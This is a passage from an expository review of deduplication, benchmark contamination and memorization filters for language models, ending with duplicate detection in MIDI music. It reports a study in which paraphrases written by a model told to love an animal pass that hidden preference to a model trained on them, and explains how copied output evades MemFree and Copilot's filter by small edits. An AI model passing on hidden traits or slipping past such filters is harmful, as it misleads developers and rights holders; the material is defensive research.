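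To see how often meanings repeat in practice, Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated collection. They drew samples of between ten thousand and a hundred million documents and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. In small samples, this distance shrank along a predictable curve as the sample grew. Above roughly ten million documents, it shrank much faster. In a collection of 44 million documents written entirely by models, the distance departed from the curve at about a tenth of that sample size.

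Some of this crowding probably comes from templates. Kazdan and colleagues used EmbeddingGemma-300m, the embedding model that Li and colleagues also chose, and over a third of the pairs it scored above 0.99 were false matches. The rise in near neighbours is real, but it overstates the rise in repeated meanings.

The training experiments leave a larger gap because they didn't test paraphrases. Kazdan and colleagues could only train models of 34 to 344 million parameters, which were too small to recognise paraphrases as repeats, so they used exact repeats instead. They drew training text with replacement from pools of 10⁵ to 10⁸ documents. The small models trained almost normally, while the larger ones lost more accuracy as the pool shrank. This shows that exact repetition harms larger models more, but the same may not be true of paraphrases, and Kazdan and colleagues describe exact repeats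 as a pessimistic proxy for them.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured the harm from exact repeats. It always devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how many times each one appeared. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was around 100 to 155 repeats, which left the model no better than one trained without repeats using about two thirds of the computation. For a model a tenth the size, the worst count was about 1,400. Repeating many documents a few times each did less harm, and that is the pattern one would expect from ordinary paraphrases and translations on the web.

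### Test questions that come back reworded

Missed matches cause a different problem when the repeated text is a test question. Developers measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and try to remove those questions from the training data first. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that had survived in another form. They counted a training example as a duplicate if it set the same task as the test question, set a broader task that included it, or supplied the key insight. This standard is looser than sharing a meaning, since a general sorting exercise could count as a duplicate of a narrower one.

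They embedded all of the data used to fine-tune the open language model Olmo 3 and 1% of the data used to pretrain it, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each question, they took the training texts with the highest cosine similarity to it and had a language model judge which were duplicates. Every question in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, had at least one duplicate among its closest matches, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

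Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some true duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs. At that rate, a question with 100 candidates and no true duplicate would get five or six false matches. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the headline figures depend heavily on how accurate that recheck was.

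Spiesberger and colleagues ran the published filters from several model releases, along with MinHash and other baselines. Combined, they removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Cosine similarity finds more duplicates, but it doesn't separate them well from other similar texts. Only about 40% of the candidates for MBPP were duplicates, though they were already the top 0.1% by similarity. Even among candidates with a similarity above 0.8, the share was 60–85%. For CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for only 28% of the problems, and the closest hundred texts included a duplicate for 76%. Deleting only the closest match would therefore leave most of the duplicates in place, but deleting the closest hundred would also remove a lot of text that isn't duplicated.

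To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require reasoning, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. After training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates, accuracy was 65–69%. The model's score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests it had learned the benchmark's style more than general reasoning, but this evidence is weak because the model scored near chance on those puzzles before the training.

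Results on the other benchmarks were less clear. Rewording did almost nothing for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and combining three kinds of change lowered the score from 37% to 28%. (At least half of that benchmark was already in Olmo 3's training data word for word, an error its developers have since fixed.) On MBPP, reworded duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points, but they also raised accuracy on a separate coding benchmark from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned to program better.

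They then repeated the MuSR test at a more realistic level of duplication, with four reworded copies of each question among 10,000 training examples. Three different models gained 10 to 11 points on questions they had not seen. They based the number of copies per question on what they found for MBPP, because Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because they duplicated 125 questions at once, 5% of the training examples were duplicates. I would therefore treat the 10-point gain as a demonstration that the effect is possible, not as an estimate of how much published scores are inflated.

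### What a paraphrase carries besides its meaning

Matching on meaning catches too few reworded test questions, and it can also ignore something that matters. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded any paraphrase that mentioned the animal or that a second model scored at 0.95 or below for faithfulness. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

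The new model picked dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a model trained on paraphrases written without the instruction. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When a dolphin-loving model faithfully paraphrased insults to dolphins, a new model trained on those paraphrases still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

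Gisler and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the paraphrases softened the insults, by checking with another model and by hand. They found softening in well under 1% of the accepted sentences. They did not have people rate the paraphrases overall, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. The writer and the learner were also the same model, and evidence that traits pass between different models is mixed. The risk is therefore demonstrated for developers who train a model on its own output, but much less certain for everyone else.

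An embedding-based filter treats two paraphrases of one sentence as the same text and keeps one, regardless of who wrote it. Deduplication would cut the 10,000 paraphrases to roughly 1,000, one for each original sentence, but the dolphin-loving model could still have written every one that remains. Nobody has tested whether 1,000 would be enough to pass on the preference. The result also casts doubt on the formula for n_eff, which treats the wording-specific parts of different documents as independent. If one model wrote all the documents, their wording may push the learner in the same direction.

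Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training text came from and testing the model that wrote it. The source and test results have to be kept with the text, because inspecting its content did not reveal the trait.

### Deleting paraphrases or labelling them

Deleting paraphrases saves computation, and the results from Abbas and colleagues and from Li and colleagues suggest that it helps a general-purpose model more than it hurts. But someone training a translation model needs to keep the translations. Spiesberger and colleagues note that many developers now also paraphrase their training data deliberately, and an embedding filter run afterwards would delete those paraphrases.

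The alternative is to keep every version and label it, as Lowry-Duda and colleagues do for repeated paragraphs in the Harvard books. They choose one paragraph in each group as its representative and wrap the others in a tag that names the group, so a short program can strip the repeats. They labelled 72.9 million paragraphs as repeats, about 5% of the collection, and 96% of the groups spanned more than one book. John Galsworthy's play *The Pigeon* appears both in separate volumes and in an anthology of three plays, so deleting the repeats could remove its text from the anthology.

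Their detector compares SimHash fingerprints, so it finds near-verbatim copies but would miss paraphrases. Only their labelling could be reused for paraphrases, and it would need more detail. For near-verbatim copies, a group number is probably enough, because few users would dispute that the paragraphs match. When embeddings are used to find paraphrases, over a third of the closest matches can be wrong, so a useful label would also record the similarity score and the embedding model, letting each user set a threshold. The label should also name the model that wrote the text, if there was one, because readers can't tell that from the text.

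A developer who labels matching texts instead of deleting them still has to embed and compare everything, and must also store and distribute the extra text. Anyone with a fixed training budget must eventually drop or down-weight some of it. Deletion is simpler and probably fine for a private collection with a single use. Labelling is safer for a public collection because later users can ignore a wrong label, whereas a wrong deletion affects all of them.

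## Filters that stop a model repeating its training data

Removing repeated text before training reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted passages in training data up to 256 times each and found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the collection. A model can still reproduce a text that appears only once, especially if the collection is small, so some developers also add a memorization filter.

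### Checking each token as the model writes

The simplest filter checks a finished answer and makes the model try again if it matches the training data. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring. If the model is very likely to produce a memorized passage, every new attempt may repeat it. A check for the whole passage also misses an answer that starts with memorized text and then diverges from it. Their own filter, MemFree, checks each token before adding it to the answer.

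A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. Suppose the filter looks for five-word runs, each token is a whole word, and the training data contains "it was the best of times". The model has written "it was the best", and its next choice is "of".

1. The program joins "of" to the last four words, giving "it was the best of".
2. It looks up this run among the stored runs from the training data.
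3. It finds the run, so it sets the probability of "of" to zero.
4. The model picks another word, such as "kind", and the program checks that one in the same way.

The program needs only one lookup per proposed token because it has already checked every earlier run of tokens. The check also covers runs that start in the user's text and end in the model's, so the model can't simply continue a passage the user has started.

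MemFree stores the runs in a Bloom filter, which never misses a stored run. Its occasional false matches do little harm, because the model picks another word. At a false-match rate of 1%, a 500-token answer would have about five words replaced unnecessarily, and the filter would need about 9.6 bits per stored run. Each tenfold cut in the rate adds about 4.8 bits per run.

Ippolito and colleagues built the filter for the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes. Storing every ten-token run took 40.5 gigabytes, while storing only repeated runs took 1.6 gigabytes. In their main experiments, they stored only runs that occur at least ten times. This is sensible because models mostly memorize repeated text, but the filter won't block a home address that appears once. If a developer counts runs after deduplication, the filter will also miss many widely copied passages because they will look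 rare.

The length of the run matters more than the Bloom filter's errors. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens and called this very conservative, because some common phrases are that long. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and about 24% as often for similar passages written after its training ended, which it can't have memorized. So roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was ordinary prediction, and a ten-token filter would block some sentences that the model would have written without having seen them.

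The filter also doesn't check where the words came from. If a user pastes in a standard software licence and asks for a corrected copy, the filter treats the licence text as leaked training data.

### Copies with small changes

A model can get past a ten-token filter by changing only one token in every ten. Every ten-token run that includes the substitute is new, so the model can copy the next nine tokens. To continue a copied passage for 50 tokens, it must change tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, and it can copy the other 45.

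Ippolito and colleagues tested how closely models follow their training data. They gave GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters 50 tokens from passages in the Pile, then compared the next 50 tokens each model produced with the original, using a score from 0 to 1 called BLEU. BLEU combines the shares of single tokens and of two-, three- and four-token runs in the output that also occur in the original. In the copy with five changes, these shares are 90%, 82%, 73% and 64%, which gives a BLEU of about 0.76.

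The study counted an output as an approximate copy if its BLEU was above 0.75, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. The least-changed copy that the filter allows scores just above that threshold. With the filter on, average BLEU stayed near 0.6 at every model size, so the outputs usually differed from the original more than the filter required. Some outputs were still nearly identical to the original, and many of these were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, the filtered output was clearly closer to the original than the unfiltered one.

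Without a filter, measured memorization was up to twice as high when approximate copies were counted along with exact ones. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their threshold may count too much or too little as a copy, and that a filter based on it could produce many false matches.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

The best-known filter in a commercial product is in Copilot, the coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Users can allow or block suggestions that match public code. In Block mode, most Copilot products compare each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with public code on GitHub, and hide the suggestion if they find a match or near match. In Allow mode, Copilot shows the suggestion with links to the matching projects and any licence it found. GitHub says that under 1% of suggestions match public code.

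A stretch of 150 characters is around four lines of code. Because the filter also compares the surrounding code, it can catch a short suggestion that completes a longer copied passage. GitHub's early announcement, *Preview* (2022), described the filter as ignoring whitespace, so re-indenting a function would not affect the match. The current description of the matching process doesn't mention whitespace or define a near match.

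The index covers every public project on GitHub.com, but not private projects or code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it may lack very recent code and code that its owner deleted before the last refresh. In Allow mode, Copilot gives references for any matching code in its chat answers, but it gives references for suggestions that appear as someone types only after the user accepts them. Copilot doesn't check code the user wrote or suggestions the user has edited.

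The index of public code also differs from the model's training data. Copilot's filter can therefore miss a passage that the model memorized from a programming textbook, and it may block a function because it resembles a project that was not in the training data. The filter stops memorized output only to the extent that the index and the training data overlap.

Block mode also doesn't cover Copilot's agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that, even if the user has chosen Block, the agent only highlights matching code in its session log, with a link to the source. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the agents, the command-line version may also output matching code in Block mode. Spark, a tool that builds whole apps, may do so too, without linking to the source. Blocking therefore works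 better for the short suggestions that appear as someone types than for the long stretches of code that agents write.

### Changes to code that an exact filter misses

Software researchers sort copied code into four types of clone by how much has changed. The table gives an example of each type, based on a short function that adds up a list called `prices` with a loop. It also shows how a filter would handle each one if it looked for 150 identical characters after removing whitespace.

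| Clone type | What differs | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | New indentation, or a note above the loop | Catches new indentation, misses code with a new comment every few lines |
| 2 | Also names and fixed values | `prices` becomes `costs` | Misses it if the name recurs every few lines |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or altered statements | A new line skips negative prices | Catches it only if 150 characters in a row are unchanged |
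| 4 | The whole method, with the same result | The loop becomes a call to a built-in sum | Misses it |

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot on a famous function from the video game *Quake* that estimates an inverse square root. Copilot stopped before it reproduced the function as published, but it output versions with the variables renamed or with every line turned into a comment.

GitHub Copilot also got past its own filter when nobody was trying to evade it. Given the start of widely copied files, it sometimes continued them with changed capitals, small errors or different spacing. The changed spacing was surprising because the filter was supposed to ignore whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. GitHub now mentions near matches, which suggests that the filter catches copies with some changes, so these results may no longer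 hold.

A developer can remove layout and comments before comparing code, which causes almost no false matches. Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder would catch renamed copies, but it would also make a lot of unrelated code look identical. For example, any two functions that add up a list with a loop would match.

Stock code causes false matches. GitHub illustrates its matching log with a function for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces certain numbers with words. The log lists several public projects that contain matching code, one of them under the GPL, a licence with conditions on reuse, but thousands of students have probably written nearly the same function independently.

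Detecting copied code with added or altered statements requires a similarity score, such as the shingle overlap that MinHash estimates. Detecting code rewritten to do the same thing a different way is harder, because no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. A detector can only run both on test inputs or compare their embeddings. It's also doubtful that a filter should try, because two programmers who each need a sorted list will often write functions that do the same thing, and blocking one because of the other would punish independent creation.

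### Measuring near-verbatim copying in long outputs

Exact matching also gives poor measurements of copying in very long outputs, where a single changed word splits one copied passage into two. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use a score called nv-recall, short for near-verbatim recall. A program splits the book and the model's output into words and finds the runs that match exactly, in the order they occur in the book. It then joins nearby runs and discards short ones, in two passes:

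- The first pass joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result under 20 words.
- The second pass joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result under 100 words.

The gap's length in the two texts must also differ by no more than one word in the first pass and three in the second. The score is the number of matched words left, divided by the length of the book. Words in the gaps don't count as matched.

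Suppose an output matches a book for 45 words, changes one word, matches for 40 more, replaces six words with six others, and then matches for another 30. The first pass joins the 45 and the 40 into a block of 85 and keeps the 30 separately. The second pass joins those two, and all 115 matching words count. If the last run had only 15 words, the first pass would discard it, and nothing would count because the remaining 85 words would fall short of the 100-word minimum.

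Ahmed and colleagues set the limits this high because they didn't know exactly what the companies had trained on, so each passage had to be long enough to rule out coincidence. The score therefore leaves out a lot by design, including paraphrases, passages in the wrong order and copies broken into small pieces. Using it, they found that production models from four companies could reproduce anywhere from a small part of a copyrighted book to nearly all of it.

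The minimum changes that MemFree forces would barely lower the score. If a model changed one token in every ten, the matching runs would be six or seven words long with one-word gaps, and the first pass would join them all. A whole book copied this way would score about 87%. A filter that did lower the score would still leave the memorized text inside the model, and a Munich court has treated such text as a possible infringing copy itself.

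### Adding up the chances of every near-copy

A researcher who can read a model's probabilities can measure copying without generating any text. The usual test splits a passage into 50 tokens of opening and 50 of continuation, then multiplies the model's probabilities for each token of the true continuation. This gives the chance of an exact copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* extends the idea to near-copies by adding up the chances of every continuation that is close enough:

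mass(z, ε) = Σ Pr(v | opening), over all continuations v within ε edits of the true one

A near-verbatim match usually allows up to five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens (ε = 5). For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B has a 0.143 probability of producing the exact continuation, and at least a 0.716 probability of producing it with up to five edits. A filter that blocked only the exact continuation would therefore miss near-copies with a combined probability of at least 0.573.

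There are too many near-copies to add up their probabilities one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to substitute two tokens out of 50. The researchers instead build continuations one token at a time, extending each partial continuation by its 40 most probable next tokens and keeping the 20 most probable results. After the last token, they have up to 800 complete continuations and add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original text. The total is a lower bound, since the search can drop some near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from random samples can need about 100,000.

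For 0.61% of the Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on, the model's most probable continuation was an exact copy. Counting every passage with at least a 0.001 chance of an exact copy raised this to 1.42%, and allowing five edits raised it to 2.57%. For passages written after training, the rate stayed near zero.

Larger models had many more passages that they reproduced only with small changes. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages that reached the 0.001 threshold only when edits were allowed was 76 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter one. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the chance of an exact copy was zero because the test limits the model to its 40 most probable tokens at each step, and the exact token was not always among them. A typical change was an extra space after a dash. A filter that removed spacing around punctuation before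 comparing would catch copies like these with almost no extra computation and without a looser threshold.

### How much probability shows memorization

The 0.001 threshold still needs justifying, because a capable model can give a high probability to a sentence that is merely predictable. Cooper and colleagues calibrate it by scoring passages that the model can't have seen. If there are *N* of these control passages, a suspected copy *s* gets the value:

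p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. The researcher claims memorization only if this is below a false-match rate chosen in advance. The test keeps false matches within that rate only if the controls resemble the suspects in source, format and length, and were not in the model's training data.

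For a single book there is no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compare it with a similar book that the model never saw. For Llama 3.1 70B and continuations of 50 tokens, this gave probability thresholds for memorization between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage can therefore show clear signs of memorization even though nobody would ever see the model write it. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. The chance that the passage appears matters more for an output filter, since the filter can only act on text that the model writes.

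### Copied plots and characters

A story can follow a novel's plot and reuse its characters without sharing any long run of words with it. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested models for this kind of copying, using 118 copyrighted novels that have published study guides. GPT-4 listed about twenty key events from each guide's summary. The researchers then gave models the opening of a story based on one of the events and asked for an original continuation. A smaller model checked which of the listed events appeared in the continuation, and a name search counted the novel's characters. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of the events or more than three of the characters.

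A separate test for copied wording gave a model 200 words of a novel to continue. An output counted as copying if more than 80% of the next 50 words appeared in the same order. The table gives results for Llama 3 70B, with recall of facts from the books scored out of 100.

| Version | Wording | Events | Characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| With an instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
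| With MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

MemFree nearly eliminated copied wording, which fell to 0.6%, but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. A copy with one word in ten changed would still count as copied wording, so the drop also means that the model rarely made only the minimum change. The version trained to follow instructions copied less of everything but also recalled fewer facts. Other models copied more events after this training, so it isn't a dependable fix.

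The event figures are less reliable than the others. When Chen and colleagues had people check the detector's results, 68% of the events it flagged were in the story, compared with 93% of the characters. A story with six flagged events would contain about four of them on average, which is below the threshold, although the detector also missed about one real event in eight. Testing the models on novels published after their training would show how many matches come from the story's opening and the conventions of its genre.

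Later researchers have reused the benchmark. *ISACL* (2025), which looks for signs of leakage in a model's internal state, uses its story test. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces a method that mainly limits copied wording. In a small experiment, the method achieved the best trade-off between fluent stories and fewer copied characters, but the researchers had to switch off one part of it because that part could make the stories less fluent.

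An attempt to imitate style can also produce copied wording. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned small models on English and Dutch public-domain works and found that the models reproduced the training passages almost exactly. An ordinary wording filter would catch most of this copying.

A filter for plots and characters would block a lot of legitimate writing. CopyBench counts a character if any of their names appears, so a story about four friends called Nick, Tom, Daisy and Jordan would match *The Great Gatsby*. Reviews, summaries and study notes repeat a book's events, and detective stories often share a body, a set of suspects and a false confession. *Anchored Decoding* points out that overlap in people and events is usually fine in news, where two accurate reports of one election must agree on who stood and who won. Counting matches can't separate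 these cases from copying, because a plagiarised novel and a review of the original can have the same number of matches.

It would also need information about which texts are fiction and what the user asked for. Even then, its errors would make it more suitable for choosing outputs for a person to review than for blocking them automatically. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) similarly treats the results of copying benchmarks in general as signals that a developer should act on, and leaves the question of infringement to a fuller legal analysis.

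## Transposition and rhythm in written music

A detector for written music compares representations of the notes, and the choice of representation largely determines which changes it ignores. A MIDI file, the usual digital format, stores each note's pitch, start, length and loudness. Pitch is a whole number, with middle C at 60 and each semitone (the step from one piano key to the next) adding 1.

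"Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" opens with C C G G A A G, or 60 60 67 67 69 69 67 in MIDI note numbers. Sung five semitones higher, it becomes 65 65 72 72 74 74 72. Comparing the two lists position by position finds no match, although a listener would recognise the tune. People hear melodies and rhythms relatively (van der Aa and Fitch, 2025, *Evidence for a shared cognitive mechanism underlying relative rhythmic and melodic perception*). A melody stays the same when every note shifts by the same amount, and a rhythm stays the same when all its durations stretch in proportion.

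| Representation | Original | Five semitones higher | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches | 60 60 67 67 69 69 67 | 65 65 72 72 74 74 72 | Nothing about pitch |
| Pitch classes | 0 0 7 7 9 9 7 | 5 5 0 0 2 2 0 | The octave |
| Intervals | 0 +7 0 +2 0 −2 | The same | The starting pitch |
| Contour | same, up, same, up, same, down | The same | The starting pitch and the size of every step |
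| Duration ratios | 1 1 1 1 1 2 | The same | The tempo and all the pitches |

A pitch class is the remainder after dividing a pitch number by 12, so every C becomes 0 and every G becomes 7. Moving a tune by whole octaves leaves its pitch classes unchanged, but any other transposition changes them. Pitch classes also don't record direction, so a leap from C up to G looks the same as a drop from C to the G below.

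Transposition doesn't change intervals, the differences between neighbouring notes. A key change halfway through a song alters every later pitch but only one interval. A single wrong note alters two intervals, the one before it and the one after it. Contour keeps only the direction of each step, so our tune and C C D D E E D have the same contour. A later section counts how many melodies become identical under each representation.

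*Grouping compositions based on similarity of music themes* distinguishes chromatic intervals, which count semitones, from diatonic intervals, which count steps of the scale. If a pianist starts our tune on E and uses only white keys, it becomes E E B B C C B. The scale steps stay the same (0, +4, 0, +1, 0, −1), but the semitones change to 0, +7, 0, +1, 0, −1. A detector would therefore treat this as a changed melody if it counted semitones, but not if it counted scale steps.

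The tune's rhythm is six one-beat notes followed by a two-beat note. At 60 beats per minute these last one second and two seconds, and at 120 they last half as long. Dividing each duration by the one before gives 1 1 1 1 1 2 at either tempo. A MIDI file stores its tempo separately from the positions of its notes, so changing the tempo setting doesn't change the lengths in beats. Ratios are still useful when someone writes the same tune in notes half as long and halves the tempo setting, because the tune sounds identical and its ratios stay the same, but every length in beats has changed.

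None of these representations includes the words, so the first line of the alphabet song has the same numbers as the first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle", which is sung to the same tune.

### Comparing whole pieces in twelve keys

Intervals work well for a single line of melody, but in a piano piece with chords, several notes start together and it isn't obvious which note follows which. A chromagram avoids this problem by using a grid with one row for each of the twelve pitch classes and one column for each moment in time.

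Malandro (2023), in *Composer's Assistant*, used chromagrams to deduplicate MIDI files before training a model that fills gaps in a composer's draft. For each file, the program takes these steps:

1. It deletes the drum tracks.
2. It moves the start of every note to the nearest sixteenth note or eighth-note triplet.
3. It cuts empty bars from the beginning and end, and shrinks any run of empty bars in the middle to one.
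4. It marks each pitch class that has at least one note starting at each moment.
5. It makes the same grid for the other eleven transpositions.

The program then keeps only one file for each set of twelve grids. Every transposition of a piece produces the same set, so the set works as a canonical form and there is no need to determine the piece's key. This is more robust than aligning pieces by their most frequent pitch, which a small edit can change.

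The grids record only where notes start, so the rule also ignores octave, instrument, loudness and note length. False matches should still be rare, because two whole pieces would have to agree at every moment. Missed matches are the larger risk, because one added note changes the grid, and a note played slightly early can too if rounding moves it to a different position. The rule therefore suits files that differ only in key, instruments or small timing errors.

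Malandro's training program removes transposed copies, then transposes each song by a random amount, from five semitones down to six up, on every pass through the data. The two steps are compatible because stray copies in other keys would give a few songs extra weight, while the random shifts apply to every song equally.

Within a single file, the program also deletes a track if it overlaps at least 90% with an earlier track for the same instrument, after a shift in time of no more than a half note (two quarter notes). Most of these tracks are echoes, which Malandro regards as a mixing decision, not a compositional one. Transposition counts as a difference here because the program compares actual pitches, so it keeps a part that follows the melody a few semitones higher. That seems right, since a harmony line is part of the composition.

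### Hard and soft duplicates in the Lakh dataset

The Lakh MIDI Dataset shows how much repetition survives a simple check. Raffel, in *The Lakh MIDI Dataset v0.1*, describes collecting the files from public websites and removing those with identical checksums. A file with one renamed track has a new checksum, so it stays. Choi and colleagues, whose study of this collection came up earlier, count 178,561 files. (Raffel's page gives 176,581, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped.)

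They divide the remaining copies into two kinds. Hard duplicates share sections of the same arrangement, with small differences such as other instruments, a new tempo, a missing track or a few added ornaments. Many probably come from users who edited and re-uploaded someone else's file. Soft duplicates keep the melody and harmony of a song but arrange them differently, for example with a waltz accompaniment. Some are so different that a listener might take them for separate songs.

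Choi and colleagues call a transposed copy a hard duplicate if almost everything else is the same, and a soft duplicate if the style or structure has also changed considerably. One of the conference's reviewers had asked them why ornaments counted as hard duplication and changes of key did not. The published rule is a reasonable answer because it classifies a transposed copy by what else changed, but someone still has to decide how much change is considerable.

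The researchers compared detectors on a subset of 17,184 files whose names give the artist and song. They counted files with matching names as duplicates, which made 10,355 of the files duplicates. Each embedding method used the lowest threshold that gave 90% precision, so the useful comparison between them is recall.

| Method | What it compares | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDI encoding hash | A fingerprint of the notes | 92.2% | 17.2% |
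| Beat position entropy | One number for how notes spread across the bar | 91.9% | 19.2% |
| Chroma-DTW | Chromagrams with the keys aligned | 82.6% | 5.0% |
| CLaMP2 | Embeddings | 90.3% | 11.7% |
| CLaMP3 | Embeddings | 90.2% | 21.0% |
| CLaMP-512 | Embeddings | 90.6% | 27.3% |
| CLaMP-1024 | Embeddings | 90.3% | 31.7% |
| MusicBERT, base | Embeddings | 90.4% | 32.4% |
| MusicBERT, small | Embeddings | 90.4% | 33.6% |
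| CAugBERT, trained on altered copies | Embeddings | 90.3% | 33.9% |
| CLaMP-1024 with CAugBERT | A match by either | 89.9% | 39.5% |
| All methods | A match by any | 88.1% | 41.1% |

CAugBERT, the network that Choi and colleagues trained on altered copies, beats the small version of MusicBERT, an existing model, by only a tiny margin. Combining it with CLaMP-1024 helped much more, and adding everything else raised recall by less than two further points.

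CLaMP3, one of the CLaMP models that other researchers built for music search, was the best of all the models at ranking. Given a song, it tended to put the other versions near the top of the list. But it found only 21.0% of the duplicates at a fixed threshold, probably because its scores aren't comparable between songs. A score that indicates a copy of one song may be typical of non-copies of another. Ranking is enough when a person looks through the search results, but automatic deletion needs a threshold that works for every song.

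### Why aligning the keys did so badly

Chroma-DTW is the only method in the comparison designed explicitly around transposition, and it did worst. It lines pieces up by their most frequent pitch, then uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one sequence in time to fit the other as closely as possible. Time warping takes a lot of computation, so the program first compares how often each pitch occurs and applies warping only to the 250 closest files for each piece.

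Three parts of this design could explain the result. Removing a bass track may change the most frequent pitch and spoil the alignment. The shortlist ignores the order of the notes, and Choi and colleagues don't specify whether they aligned the keys before making it. If they didn't, many transposed copies would never have reached the full comparison. Ignoring octaves and letting time stretch also makes unrelated songs with similar chords look alike, which may be why no threshold reached 90% precision.

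The experiment didn't separate these causes, and it didn't test Malandro's rule or intervals, so its result is evidence against this particular combination but only weak evidence about transposition invariance in general. CAugBERT's training data also included transposed copies. Choi and colleagues don't report how many duplicates in the test were in a different key. If few were, a method could handle key changes perfectly and still gain very little recall.

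### Labels taken from file names

The labels also contain errors. Raffel warns that the file names have "some inaccuracy", and the hash gives a rough estimate of how much. It matches only files with identical encoded notes, so its precision should be close to 100%, but measured against the labels it was 92.2%. When Choi and colleagues checked, they found that the detector had correctly matched pairs that the labels treated as different songs, because files were attached to the wrong song or a song had different titles in different countries.

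Although the study set out to find hard duplicates, matching by file name also counts every other version of a song as a duplicate. A detector's recall falls when it correctly ignores a new waltz arrangement. The 33.9% figure therefore probably understates the share of hard duplicates the network found, but the true share is unknown because nobody has labelled them separately.

A threshold tuned on famous pop songs also transfers badly to a broader collection. In the listening check described earlier, only 72.9% of the files retrieved from the full collection were real duplicates, compared with about 90% on the labelled subset. Of the irrelevant files, 79.3% were fugue-like pieces or short passages for one instrument, which are uncommon in the subset.

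Choi and colleagues therefore published three lists of files to remove. One covers only copies of songs in the labelled subset, which suits people who train pop generators. The other two cover the full collection, one at the tuned thresholds and one at the stricter threshold of 0.99. The stricter list removes 38,134 files, or 21.4%, about 12,000 more than the 26,167 that exact matching of the encoded notes would have removed. In each group of copies, the program keeps the file with the most notes.

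The strict list is the safest default for most uses because the listening check found few errors in it. It leaves most soft duplicates in place, so it can't guarantee a clean split between training and test songs. The study didn't measure whether removing the files changes how well a music generator trains or scores.

### Searching for a copied passage

Deduplication compares whole files, but a generated piece may copy only a few bars. *Assessing Data Replication in Symbolic Music via Adapted Structural Similarity Index Measure* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard measure of image similarity to find such short copies. The adapted measure, SSIMuse, treats music as a piano roll, a picture with time on one axis, pitch on the other and a mark wherever a note starts.

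The program folds all octaves together and then compares the two rolls one bar at a time. A bar's score, *s*, is the Jaccard overlap between the marks in the two rolls, the same measure that MinHash estimates for text. To stop a short copy from disappearing in the average, each bar is its own weight:

ŝ = Σ s² / Σ s

Suppose two 16-bar excerpts overlap by 0.1 in every bar, as unrelated music might. The ordinary average and the weighted score are both 0.1. If one bar is instead an exact copy, the average rises only to 0.16, but the weighted score rises to 0.46.

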